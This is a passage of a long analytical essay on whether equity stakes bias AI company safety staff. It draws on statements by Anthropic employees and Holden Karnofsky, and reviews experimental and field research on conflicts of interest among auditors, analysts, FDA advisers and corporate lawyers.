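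Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He thought it could distort his judgment of the evidence, or that he could judge the evidence correctly and still prefer what was best for a shareholder to what was best for the world. He thought refusing the equity would greatly reduce both problems and show outsiders that he had no stake. But he added that a cash salary can bias people too, because someone who annoys colleagues may lose it.

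He decided to accept the equity for now, partly because he could give much of it away. He also listed private reasons, including security, the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, helping his family and perhaps raising children. He planned to discuss the question with colleagues and friends and said he might sell or give up the shares if his influence at Anthropic grew. By then, however, he would probably have more vested shares, so giving them up would cost him more.

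Carlsmith was less sure what companies should do. They could pay everyone in cash, or pay only safety staff in cash at a similar total value. If they did neither, safety staff could take large pay cuts through company policy or informal pressure to refuse equity. He worried that lower pay would push people who care about both safety and money into jobs building more capable models.

### An employee who thinks equity hardly matters

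Another Anthropic employee said in the same discussion that his shares had little effect on his decisions. He said he didn't notice himself thinking about his equity when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money, and that if money drove him, he would put much more effort into reducing his taxes. He had found it easy to pledge half his equity to charity. He had also considered committing all of it, mainly so that Anthropic would have at least one employee who was visibly free of this bias.

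He worried much more about his surroundings. He thought that even living in Berkeley rather than San Francisco could affect someone's views on AI at least ten times as much as equity did. He also mentioned the wish to keep a stable, prestigious job, the fear of saying something wrong or hurtful, and the pleasure of being among those who know what is going on.

One reader replied that people can't see everything that influences their decisions, so failing to notice a bias is poor evidence that it isn't there. The employee agreed that outsiders had good reason to doubt him, but remained confident about his own case. Another participant accepted that friends and colleagues might distort judgment more than equity does, and concluded that people should refuse equity and also plan how to handle social pressure.

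The employee also argued that giving up his own shares would barely change his charitable reasons for wanting Anthropic to succeed, because many colleagues would donate to the same causes. TechCrunch estimates that the pledges and Anthropic's match come to about $76 billion. If he pledged $5 million with the three-for-one match, his charities would receive $20 million. A 10% fall in the share price would reduce that by $2 million, and the total from all the pledges and the match by $7.6 billion. If he cares about all those causes, he has a very strong reason to protect the share price, and paying him in cash instead of shares would barely weaken that reason.

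An Anthropic shareholder in the same discussion also believed that many colleagues who sold stock in earlier rounds had used the proceeds to exercise more options, because this could multiply what they could eventually donate. If so, selling shares didn't necessarily make them less dependent on Anthropic's success, and a company that looked only at sales would underestimate their conflict of interest.

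Participants also disagreed about whether a warning is more convincing when it comes from a shareholder. One argued that people are more credible when they speak against their own financial interests. Another replied that the public can't tell what those interests are, since many people think AI companies talk about extinction to attract investors. But he could imagine an employee persuading colleagues by pointing out that a delay would hurt her shares as much as theirs.

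### Karnofsky's disclosures

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has a conflict of interest through his marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. She also held equity in OpenAI, where she used to work. Around 2023, when he was turning to safety standards for AI companies, he wrote that he often opened meetings by disclosing the marriage. He had not ruled out deciding that the conflict made it impossible for him to work in this area.

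At the time, he said she had pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity and none of her OpenAI equity. The pledge was not legally binding, and he declined to reveal the exact amount. In 2024 he moved to a role without authority over grants. A commenter suggested he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money from a pause in AI development, and asked whether his household would sell any of its equity.

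Karnofsky answered that whether to sell was his wife's decision and that she had no immediate plan to sell all of the shares. He said the shares carried important voting rights, and that selling them would hardly make him impartial, since he would still be married to the company's president. He said he would have the world pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of the equity. He added that people who inferred his opinions from his marriage had been wrong more than once.

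In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic, where his work has included the Responsible Scaling Policy. In a later interview, speaking only for himself, he said that he wouldn't base a pause on how capable a model was. He would stop if there were clear signs that a dangerous model wanted to do harm. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether a pause would lead governments and competitors to act or only leave Anthropic behind. This resembles the reasoning Anthropic later gave for dropping its promise.

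Fore's estimate for each founder is about $19.9 billion. If the 80% pledge still holds and applies to that amount, a 10% fall in the share price would cost the couple about $400 million and their charities about $1.6 billion. Karnofsky's openness lets other people decide how far to trust his arguments, but it doesn't reduce what his family would lose. His argument about pausing may still be right, and people with no stake in Anthropic have also worried that a pause by one careful company would achieve little.

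### Why these cases are hard to generalise from

Staff members' own accounts of their motives can't settle whether equity biases them. An employee whose shares affect him without his noticing will say they have no effect, just as an unaffected employee would. Coxon's admission that he likes the money is easier to believe because it made him look worse, but it explains why he kept his shares, not whether they affected his judgment. Laboratory experiments can test people's judgment without relying on their own accounts.

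Staff who become publicly known are also a poor sample. Suppose 100 employees at one company have serious doubts and their shares keep 90 of them quiet, while only 10 at another company have such doubts and all of them speak. Outsiders would see 10 critics at each company and couldn't tell that shares had kept anyone quiet. Reporters also have more reason to write about a resignation or a dismissal than about a tester who softens a sentence in a risk report.

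There are few cases, and most of the sums involved are unknown. Ho and Kokotajlo gave figures for what they stood to lose, but Coxon and the three dismissed researchers haven't. Some of these people don't assess risks. Most of the episodes are about speaking out, and none shows how someone interpreted an ambiguous test result.

A fair comparison would also need people who do the same work without shares. METR's staff come close, but their views on AI may have led them to choose a nonprofit. "Pacing the Frontier" is the only one of these episodes with enough participants to compare employees with one another. If shares discourage people from calling for a slowdown, employees who had not yet reached their six-month cliff should have signed more often than colleagues in similar jobs with years of vested equity. But early employees' ties to the AI safety community could hide the effect of their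 shares here too.

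## Laboratory experiments on judgment under a financial stake

Nobody can know what Marta, the tester in the earlier examples, would have written in a risk report without her 250,000 options. Psychologists and economists avoid this problem by giving people the same facts, randomly assigning some of them a stake in the answer, and comparing the two groups' judgments. Random assignment leaves only chance differences in other factors, such as experience, so a clear gap between the groups can be attributed to the stake.

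Some of these experiments also pay participants for accuracy. A participant who puts a high price on her client's company may believe that price or may only be helping the client. She then gives a second estimate in private and earns a bonus if it is close to the answer of neutral experts, so she has no reason to exaggerate. Any remaining gap reflects what people believe.

A gap between the estimates of people with and without a stake doesn't show which group is more accurate. If people with a stake put the chance of an accident at 3% and people without one put it at 5%, the stake has moved the estimate by two percentage points, but the true figure could still be 1% or 10%.

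### Two readings of one accident

Early experiments of this kind dealt with bargaining. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, asked people to reach an agreement with an opponent. If they failed to settle, a strike cost both sides money. The negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome tended to favour their own side.

In *Biased judgments of fairness in bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of students negotiate a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student played the injured plaintiff, the other played the defendant, and both read the same file. Before negotiating, each predicted what a judge would award and said what settlement would be fair. Plaintiffs gave higher figures than defendants, even though accurate predictions earned a bonus.

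The experimenters also varied when the students learned which side they were on. Some knew before they read the file, and others found out only afterward. The predictions of those who found out afterward were much closer together, and more of their negotiations ended in a settlement. Both groups knew their side when they made their predictions, so the bias must have arisen mostly during the reading. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concluded from this and related work that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. They also found it outside the laboratory, in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

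Like the students who knew their side first, AI testers know whose model they are testing before they read any results. A company could imitate the other condition by giving reviewers transcripts from several developers' models with the names removed, and revealing which model was its own only after they had rated them all. Competitors would have to cooperate, and experienced testers might recognise their own company's model by its style.

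### Auditors, buyers and sellers

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) first tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that they were working as the company's external auditor, and the rest that they were working for a potential investor in the company.

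The auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The company's auditors also valued the disputed items more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant. Older and more experienced auditors were no less affected.

The gap is small, but the experiment put little pressure on participants, because their pay didn't depend on their answers and they didn't have to justify them to a client. They also had reason to be careful, since they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias" and had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice.

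The second experiment added financial incentives. The researchers recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent advising each. All four read the same material about a company, E-Settle. The agents commented publicly on their clients' valuations, and the clients then negotiated a price. Each agent also gave the experimenters a private valuation. A panel of eight accounting and finance professors had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose private valuation came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3.

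The agents' other pay came in three forms. Some received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus 50 cents for every million dollars the price moved in their client's favour. The rest received $3 plus whatever the client chose to give them afterwards, up to $10.

Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The $7.8 million gap is more than half of the experts' figure, and it did not depend significantly on how the agents were paid. Agents on the flat fee also favored their client, although they had nothing to gain by it and could lose the accuracy bonus.

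In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received the flat $9, but the contact between agent and client varied. Some agents never met their client, some sat beside theirs, and some first spent a few minutes getting to know theirs. The gap appeared again. Agents who never met their client leaned towards the client's interest by $1.4 million on average and the other agents by $3.5 million, though with so few people this difference could be due to chance.

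The table shows what the agents privately thought the company was worth, and how far they thought their role had moved that figure.

| Experiment | Agent for | Average private valuation | Shift that agents put down to their role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Buyer | $9.8 million | $0.13 million down |
| Second | Seller | $17.6 million | $0.89 million up |
| Third | Buyer | $11.3 million | $0.61 million down |
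| Third | Seller | $16.5 million | $1.14 million up |

The agents knew that their role had affected them, but they greatly underestimated the effect. In the third experiment, 57% of them bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were right. The Anthropic employee who said he never noticed his equity influencing his arguments may be correct about himself, but people in these experiments who felt only slightly biased were often badly biased.

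Moore and colleagues think that loyalty to the client mattered more than money. They suggest that someone paid to take a side can explain her behaviour by the money without believing what she said, while someone without that excuse is more likely to come to believe it. If so, paying AI testers in cash rather than shares would leave much of the bias in place, because they would still work for the company whose model they judge.

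The experiment was a weak test of the effect of money, though. It had about nine agents in each of six combinations of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The sums were also tiny. If the company sold for $14 million, a 10% change in the price altered an agent's pay by 70 cents. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Marta about $2.1 million, three million times as much.

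### Committee members paid in stock

Magilke, Mayhew and Pike (2009), in *Are Independent Audit Committee Members Objective?*, used students in an experimental market to study how stock pay affects audit committee members, the directors who oversee a company's accounts and its external auditor. Some students received no stock-like pay, some had pay that followed the wealth of current shareholders, and some had pay that followed the wealth of future shareholders.

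The students without stock-like pay were the most objective. Those whose pay was tied to current shareholders' interests preferred aggressive reporting, which makes a company look better than it is. Those whose pay was tied to future shareholders' interests preferred overly conservative reports. Magilke and colleagues concluded that cash gives the strongest incentive for unbiased reporting.

The two biases are opposite because current shareholders sell and future shareholders buy. If a share is worth $10 and an overly optimistic report raises its price to $12, the seller gains $2 at the buyer's expense. If an overly pessimistic report lowers the price to $8, the buyer gains $2 at the seller's expense.

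AI company staff can gain from either a rise or a fall in the share price. An employee with vested options and a date on which she can sell gains from good news before that date. A recruit who will receive her options next month gains from bad news until then, because a lower share price would give her a lower exercise price. If both wrote about the same test, they would have opposite financial interests, although both would count as employees with equity.

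An experiment with real committee members seems at first to contradict the one with students. In *Audit Committee Compensation, Fairness, and the Resolution of Accounting Disagreements* (2012), 56 experienced audit committee members from public companies considered a dispute in which the external auditor wanted the accounts corrected and management didn't. The researchers varied the members' pay between cash alone, cash with short-term options, and cash with long-term options. Members with long-term options were more likely to support the auditor.

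The two results are consistent if the effect of shares depends on when the holder can sell them. Someone who must hold shares for years gains little from a flattering report that the company will have to correct before she sells. The students whose pay was tied to the interests of future shareholders also preferred caution. But the researchers who tested the students counted excessive caution as a bias, while those who tested the committee members treated support for the auditor as good judgment. The second result also needs to be replicated, because each pay group had fewer than 20 members.

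Members who held long-term options thought it less fair to shareholders to leave the correction out, and this apparently accounted for the whole effect of the options on their decisions. The members could therefore have believed they were acting on principle. Safety staff who hold shares for years might likewise become sincerely more concerned about harm to the company, though much of the damage from a dangerous model may never affect the share price.

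A third experiment, in *The influence of director stock ownership and board discussion transparency* (2013), used 72 active company directors. Management insisted on an aggressive way of recording revenue, and the company's head of internal audit proposed a more conservative one. Directors who owned stock were more likely to oppose management when the directors' own decisions were more transparent, but transparency made no difference for directors without stock. The researchers concluded that transparency helps when directors' pay threatens their independence. An AI company could apply this by recording which staff agreed or disagreed with each conclusion of a risk report, though dissenters might then stay quiet for fear of their managers.

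### Internal auditors and the success of the company

Internal auditors are more like AI safety staff than external auditors are, because they check their own employer's work. *Incentives for dishonesty* (Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 95 internal auditors at two professional conferences in Germany. More than 75% had some variable pay, and for 60% of that group it depended partly on the company's success.

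Each auditor had three minutes to find the 10 wrong answers in a list of 30 sums, then received the correct answers and marked another participant's sheet. For 50 of the auditors, these marks determined participants' pay. In one round, each person's pay depended only on the marks someone else gave them. In another, the better scorer in a pair won most of the money. In a third, the two partners shared their earnings, so raising a partner's score by one point earned the marker an extra €1.

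When the marks didn't affect their own pay, the auditors marked accurately on average. When they competed with the person whose work they marked, they lowered the scores by 22%. When they shared earnings with that person, they raised the scores by 16%, and eleven of them awarded a perfect score, though only two people had achieved one. The shared-earnings round is the most like owning shares, since a shareholder also gains when a colleague's work looks good.

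Even then, 35 of the 50 marked truthfully, and 29 did so in all three rounds. The markers had the correct answers in front of them, so most of those who changed a score did so knowingly. This dishonesty differs from the bias in the E-Settle experiments, where the right answer was uncertain and whole groups were biased without knowing by how much. A tester who reports how many dangerous questions a model answered is in much the same position as the markers. Deciding whether automation "plausibly explains" a faster pace of research is more like valuing E-Settle.

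The evidence on shares themselves is mixed. According to Balafoutas and colleagues, Arnold Schneider argued in 2003 that internal auditors respond to rewards much as managers do. But in *Determining whether there are any Effects of Incentive Compensation and Stock Ownership* (2010), Schneider asked internal auditors whether they would extend an audit when the facts called for it, and neither incentive pay nor stock ownership affected their answers. A sizeable proportion were reluctant to extend it.

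One researcher used randomised response, a method that protects people who admit to something embarrassing. In a common version, each person secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is truthful, but the researcher can still estimate how many people would truthfully say "yes". If 60% say "yes", about 50% did so because of the coin. The other 10% come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of people would truthfully say "yes".

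The coin makes people answer more honestly, but it also makes the results less precise. With 100 people per group and a true rate of 20%, the margin of error would be almost two and a half times as wide as with a direct question. A moderate effect of stock ownership could therefore have gone unnoticed, though probably not a very large one.

According to *CAE Remuneration and Financial Reporting Quality* (2021), Omar and Stewart (2015) found that pay tied to company performance threatened the objectivity of internal auditors in both Australia and Malaysia, while pay tied to individual performance was less of a threat. Balafoutas and colleagues report that Omar and Stewart attributed this to the auditors' concern for their job security and long-term careers.

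Church and Schneider, in *Internal Auditor Involvement In Internal Control System Design?*, found that internal auditors who had helped design a control system stayed objective about it, contrary to the expectation that they would be reluctant to find fault with it. This finding is a modest reason to worry less about AI staff who test safeguards they helped to build.

### Disclosure and checklists

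If people can't see their own bias, they might at least disclose their stake, as Holden Karnofsky did when he opened meetings by mentioning his marriage to Anthropic's president. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* stresses that most of the trouble with such conflicts comes from honest bias, not corruption, and lists disclosure among the usual proposals. Cain, who wrote his dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University on disclosure, found that the practice has many shortcomings.

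Disclosure helps only if readers correct for the bias by roughly the right amount. Suppose Marta would rate a model's danger at 5 out of 10 if she held no stock options, but her options lead her to say 3. A reader who knows about the options might add one point and arrive at 4, which is closer but still too low. But if Marta feels she has done her duty by disclosing and becomes less careful about her bias, she might say 1. The same correction would then leave the reader at 2, further from 5 than if she had disclosed nothing.

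Marta also couldn't tell the reader how much to add to correct for her bias. In the second E-Settle experiment, the average valuation from the buyer's side was $4.2 million below the experts', but a buyer's agent who honestly described her own bias would have put it at about $130,000.

Checklists can also make judgment more lenient. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* reports an experiment with experienced Big Four auditors, some of whom used a checklist showing whether a company's disclosure contained all the required parts. The checklist gave no information on whether the accounting was appropriate, yet the auditors who used it were more lenient towards aggressive reporting. The effect was stronger when management had hired them than when an independent audit committee had. An AI company's risk report also has to cover a list of required topics, and a reviewer who has ticked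 them all may feel that the evidence is sound even though she has only checked that it is included.

Reminding people why their work matters may reduce the bias that a financial stake creates. *Counteracting the Directional Influence of Incentives on Auditor Judgment*, a dissertation from Emory University, reports an experiment on auditors whose incentives favoured one conclusion. It suggests that focusing auditors on the intrinsic aspects of the task is a promising way to limit the incentives' effect on their judgment. Many safety staff joined because they cared about the task, so they may already have some of this protection.

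Physicians were also biased in their own favor when judging conflict-of-interest policies for medicine, and financial planners showed a similar but stronger bias about policies for their own field, according to Medical Xpress (2012). An AI employee who argues that equity does little harm may be right, but she is poorly placed to judge.

### From one session to a career at an AI company

The finding most likely to apply to AI safety staff is that a person's role shifts her judgment more when the evidence is ambiguous. Much of the evidence on AI risk is ambiguous, and no panel of professors can supply the right answer. If a role shifted close decisions on AI by as much as it shifted the auditors' approvals, two more of the close calls in a report with 25 of them would favour the company.

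It is less clear that shares would add much to the effect of the role. The experiment that found the clearest distortion from stock-like pay used students. Among professionals, long-term options made committee members more cautious, transparency changed how stock-owning directors behaved, and stock made no detectable difference to Schneider's internal auditors. The clearest effects on professionals came from whom they worked for or from pay that rose with the marks they gave.

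Because the laboratory stakes were small, the experiments could understate or overstate the bias that shares cause. A $20 million holding is a far stronger temptation than 70 cents. But Moore and colleagues' explanation implies that an obvious payment changes what people say more than what they believe. Shares may not work like an obvious payment, because staff receive them for years without anyone linking them to a particular finding. Shares also make an employee a part-owner, which could strengthen the loyalty that swayed the E-Settle agents.

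Marta also has a better reason to be accurate than a $3 bonus, since a mistake could kill people. That would help if she were careless, but much less if she were unaware of her bias. Moore and colleagues make the same point about tougher penalties for accounting fraud, which are based on the assumption that people can see their bias and choose to drop it.

The experiments lasted a single session, while an AI tester may hold shares for years. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) propose moral seduction theory, which holds that professionals are often unaware of how compromised they have become over their careers. On this view, somebody who accepts a slightly generous reading of the results this year will find a generous reading normal next year, so a one-hour experiment would underestimate the harm. But a career also allows for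 correction, because a tester may see a model she called safe cause trouble and remember it when she writes her next report.

Participants in most of these experiments also judged alone, whereas several people at an AI company usually review a risk report. Review removes random mistakes much better than it removes a bias that the reviewers share. Suppose each reviewer rates danger on a scale of 0 to 10 with a typical random error of 2 points, and working for the company and owning its shares lowers everyone's rating by 1 point. Averaging nine reviewers' ratings cuts the random error to about 0.7 points but leaves the 1-point bias unchanged. The agreement among the nine would also make the low rating look more reliable than it is.

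Colleagues who disagree about AI, or whose holdings differ widely, would share less of the bias, and their arguments might bring up evidence that some of them had missed. A reviewer from outside the company would probably help more, as long as she doesn't see the company as her client. The Big Four auditors were also outsiders to the companies they judged, but reading that a company had hired them made them more lenient.

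## Studies of auditors, lawyers and expert advisers who hold a stake

Researchers have also used the records of real overseers, such as company lawyers, internal auditors and experts who advise on new drugs, to look for the effect of a financial stake. These people have far more to gain or lose than laboratory volunteers, and many spend years in the role. But nobody assigned their stakes at random. Companies choose whom to pay in equity, and investors choose which shares to buy, so a link between shares and lenient judgment doesn't prove that the shares caused the leniency.

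Suppose a study covers 100 fast-growing companies and 100 slow-growing ones. Because rapid growth is hard to account for, 10% of the fast-growing companies later have to correct their accounts, compared with 2% of the slow-growing ones. If 80 of the fast-growing companies and 20 of the slow-growing ones pay their directors in stock options, then 8.4% of the companies that use options will correct their accounts, against 3.6% of the rest, even if the options have no effect on anybody.

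### Directors and analysts

The main field study of audit committees is *Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements* (Archambeault, DeZoort and Hermanson, 2008). It compared 153 companies that had corrected their accounts because of error or fraud with 153 matched companies that hadn't. Both short-term and long-term stock options for committee members were associated with more corrections. The researchers had expected this of short-term options, but they had expected long-term options to make corrections less likely.

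The long-term result conflicts with the experiment in which committee members with long-term options were more likely to support the auditor. Archambeault and colleagues generally got the same findings with other measures and models. Still, matching removes only measurable differences, and a board's willingness to take risks is hard to measure. Corrections are also an ambiguous sign of failure. If options made committee members more careful, their companies might correct their accounts more often because the members caught more mistakes.

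Analysts at banks and brokers publish forecasts and advise clients which shares to buy, and they sometimes own the shares they rate. Chan, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Analysts’ stock ownership and stock recommendations*, found that analysts who did so worked harder on the company and gave more informative recommendations, but also predicted higher share prices. They also found that 56% of these analysts gave up their holding while still advising clients to buy, although the rules prohibit analysts from trading against their own recommendations (Bradley, 2018, *Discussion of “analyst stock ownership and stock recommendations”*).

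The study covered reports from 74 firms between 2003 and 2012, according to freewritings.law (2018), a law blog. The analysts who owned shares had more experience and a better forecasting record, which may explain why their recommendations were more informative. They may also have been optimistic before they bought the shares, since an analyst who thinks a share is cheap has a reason both to buy it and to predict a higher price.

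Analysts can also lean towards a company when only their employer has a stake in it. *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations* (Lin and McNichols, 1998) compared analysts whose banks had helped a company sell its shares with analysts at unconnected firms. The banks' analysts gave significantly more favourable recommendations and growth forecasts, but their earnings forecasts were generally no higher. This may be because the company soon publishes its actual earnings, while a forecast of long-term growth can go unchallenged for years.

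### Experts who vote on new drugs

Drug advisers do work that is more like an AI tester's. The US Food and Drug Administration asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about drugs, often when the evidence of benefit or harm is uncertain. Some members have financial ties to the company that wants the drug approved or to its competitors.

Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members from 1997 to 2011. The table converts her results into the chance that a member votes for the sponsor, assuming that members without ties do so half the time. The ranges, calculated from her significance tests, show how uncertain each figure is.

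| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, relative to members without ties | Chance of voting for the sponsor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | – |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% | 43–64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% | 51–68% |
| Seat on an advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% | 62–94% |

Pham-Kanter concluded that ties to the sponsor alone bias votes, while ties to both the sponsor and its competitors don't, though the ranges for those two groups overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a tester at Anthropic who kept OpenAI shares from an earlier job might be more impartial than her colleagues, since a delay at Anthropic could help OpenAI. But the two holdings would not cancel out if she had to warn about a danger in AI generally, because the warning could lower both share prices.

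These financial ties were not only shares, so the largest figure is easy to misuse. AJMC, a journal on managed health care, reported that Pham-Kanter described at a conference a rise from 50% to 85% for members who advised the sponsor "or had some kind of financial or ownership stake". Her published figure is for members of advisory boards, who advise the company, get to know its staff and may hope for more work. The effect may therefore have more to do with the relationship than with money.

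An earlier study, from 2006, found a smaller link. One of its authors, a former FDA official, called the link "small" in testimony for the consumer group CSPI (2024).

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that committee members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but significantly less likely under a broader one. Members' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than their finances did. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, warn that ties to industry may go together with relevant expertise. A specialist could favour a drug because she has treated patients who need it, and the company could have hired her for the same experience.

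Cooper and Golec also found that after Congress passed a law that effectively excluded members with conflicts, the average expertise of committee members fell sharply and members voted for approval more often. Less expert members may find it harder to challenge a company's evidence. The mix of drugs under review may also have changed, because the FDA has some choice over which drugs it sends to a committee. AJMC reports that the share of drugs sent to a committee fell from about half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

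An AI company that took every shareholder off its risk reviews could lose expertise, because its most experienced testers usually own the most shares. Keeping the same people and paying them in cash would avoid this, provided they agreed to stay.

Cooper and Golec reported that FDA advisory committees whose members had conflicts of interest agreed more often with the agency's final decision and with the stock market's prediction, according to Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds “Conflicts of Interest” Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* (2015). Agreement with the FDA is a weak test of accuracy, though, because the agency usually follows its committees, so a biased vote could help produce the decision it is later checked against. Joseph Daval, a lawyer who studied the agency's decisions from 2010 to 2021, said they matched the committees' advice on approvals 86% of the time.

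The advisers may also have had little to gain from any one vote. *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?* (Golec and Vernon, 2009) found that committee meetings had weak or statistically insignificant effects on the share prices of the companies concerned. If so, a member with $50,000 in the sponsor's shares would usually have gained or lost little through her vote. But share prices may have already moved if investors guessed the result before the meeting, and an average can hide large movements at small companies that depend on a single drug. An AI company that depends on one family of models is more like those small companies than like a large drug maker with many products.

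The FDA's advisory committees include patient and consumer representatives as well as scientists, and some of these representatives belong to organisations that drug companies fund. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to the scientists' ties. AI safety groups that hope for donations from Anthropic's staff could have a similar indirect interest in the company's share price, even if they own no shares.

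Experts may keep quiet even without an obvious financial reason to. Sean Tunis, who worked on the equivalent committee for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, told the conference that experts would raise doubts about the evidence in private, but almost none would at a microphone. The committee eventually asked its members for ratings, which didn't force them to make a decision. An AI company could likewise ask each tester how dangerous she thinks a model is before asking whether it should be released.

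### Internal auditors who share in the profits

Many internal auditors have a stake in the results of the company they check. FM magazine's *Internal auditors’ job satisfaction higher with incentive pay, survey finds* (2014) reports that in a survey of 1,600 internal auditors, 39% of audit staff and about half of chief audit executives received bonuses that depended on profits or revenue.

The auditors with these bonuses reported greater loyalty to their employer and said their objectivity hadn't suffered. They may have been wrong about their objectivity, since loyalty seems to have biased the agents in the E-Settle experiments more than the agents realized.

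Chen, Chung, Peters and Wynn surveyed 183 organisations listed on the New York Stock Exchange and analysed their accounts for 2006, according to the Journal of Accountancy. External auditors can rely on internal auditors' work if they consider it objective. They charged higher fees when the internal auditors' pay depended on company performance, and the link was stronger for shares and options than for cash bonuses.

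Higher fees suggest that the external auditors trusted the internal auditors less and did more of the checking themselves. Riskier companies might pay more for an audit regardless of how they pay their own staff, so the fees don't show whether the internal auditors were biased. In 2003 Schneider found that pay linked to the share price could make internal auditors more lenient about breaches of accounting rules, but his later survey did not support this.

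Pressure from managers is easier to document than bias from owning shares. In a survey of 494 chief audit executives, covered by the Journal of Accountancy, more than half said that someone had directed them at least once to omit or change an important finding. Nearly half had been told not to audit high-risk areas. Auditors could receive such instructions even if they were paid entirely in cash, but owning shares would give them another reason to obey.

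### Company lawyers and an attempt to isolate the effect of equity

A company's general counsel, or head lawyer, is probably the closest match to a senior member of an AI company's risk staff, because she works for one employer and advises on uncertain dangers, such as whether a new product will injure customers.

*Corporate General Counsel and Financial Reporting Quality* (Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam, 2015) found that companies whose general counsel was among their five best-paid officers had lower-quality financial reports and more aggressive accounting. The researchers concluded that highly paid general counsel tolerate moderately aggressive behaviour but stop it before it breaks the accounting rules. They measured total pay, not equity. The pattern may also exist because companies that want aggressive accounts promote lawyers who will go along with them.

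In *Executive Lawyers*, Morse, Wang and Wu (2016) tried to isolate the effect of equity. Their working paper, which had not been peer-reviewed, covers large and medium-sized US companies and some smaller ones from 1995 to 2012. They measured a lawyer's stake by how much she gained when the share price rose 1%, which averaged $55,000. Marta, the tester in the earlier examples, would gain $207,500 on her 250,000 options if the price rose 1% from $83.

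First, they estimated the effect of hiring a lawyer into a company's top ranks by matching companies that hired one with similar companies that had none. In the year before the hiring, 5.4% of the hiring companies were in a period covered by a shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud. Hiring the lawyer was associated with a fall in that share of about 1.7 percentage points a year, or 31.4% of the earlier rate.

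They then had to separate the effect of a lawyer's equity from the effect of the kind of company that offers a lot of it, so they compared lawyers hired from law firms with lawyers hired from other companies, using 414 matched hires. They assumed that lawyers from law firms would react less to equity at first, because they were loyal to their profession, trained to avoid risk and still learning the business. If companies that offer a lot of equity are simply riskier, fraud should rise with equity in both groups. If equity also distracts lawyers from preventing fraud, fraud should rise more in the group hired from other companies.

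Higher equity was associated with an annual fraud rate about 0.4 percentage points lower among lawyers hired from law firms, but about 0.9 points higher among those hired from other companies. Morse and colleagues attribute the 1.3-point difference to equity. That difference is for a fairly large increase in equity (one standard deviation), which gives the lawyer another $22,000 for each 1% rise in the share price. It would raise the company's fraud rate to about 5.0%, compared with 3.7% after a typical hire.

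High equity reduces the lawyer's benefit from 31.4% to 6.6% of the company's original fraud rate, a loss of about four fifths. Morse and colleagues summarise this as lawyers "preventing 25% fewer breaches", but the 25% is a share of the original fraud rate, not of the lawyer's benefit.

The estimate is imprecise. The strictest test is compatible with anything from a 0.2-point reduction in fraud to a 2.8-point increase. Controlling for the chief executive's equity, because some companies give everyone at the top a large stake, raises the estimate to 1.5 points. The strictest test found no statistically significant effect on lawsuits overall, which include the product liability and personal injury cases most like the harm an AI model might do.

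The method also depends on the assumption about law firms. About a third of the estimated effect comes from the fall in fraud among lawyers from law firms, which could be chance. If companies hired experienced corporate lawyers on generous terms just as they entered a riskier period, the estimated effect of equity would include part of the added risk.

Even if equity causes the extra fraud, it may do so by changing how lawyers spend their time. Morse and colleagues describe a lawyer who can either help the business grow, which raises the share price, or look for problems, which usually doesn't. A tester who also helps prepare models for launch has a similar choice, and might put off a difficult test for months without misreading any results.

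Morse and colleagues' evidence fits two explanations. The company may have to offer equity to attract lawyers, and the equity then draws them away from oversight. Or the company may deliberately use equity to encourage its lawyers to help it expand. Paying them in cash might solve the problem in the first case, but in the second the company would probably find another way to direct their attention to growth.

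General counsel's equity had no detectable effect on accounting violations or insider trading, areas where they sign documents and can be personally liable. Morse and colleagues cite research finding that 93% of the people US regulators held responsible for misreported accounts had lost their jobs by the end of the case. A lawyer who expects a violation to end her career has a strong reason to prevent it, whatever shares she owns. An AI tester whose name doesn't appear on a risk report has less reason to fear being wrong.

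### Which overseers most resemble AI risk staff

The table ranks the groups by how closely they resemble an AI company's risk staff. The closest groups depend on one company for their living and judge uncertain dangers. Internal auditors rank above drug advisers because an auditor who loses the job loses their main income, although the evidence drug advisers judge is more like a tester's.

| Rank | Group | Depends on the company it judges? | What it judges | What a stake went with |
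|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General counsel | Yes | Legal risks, many of them uncertain | More fraud lawsuits; no detectable change in accounting violations |
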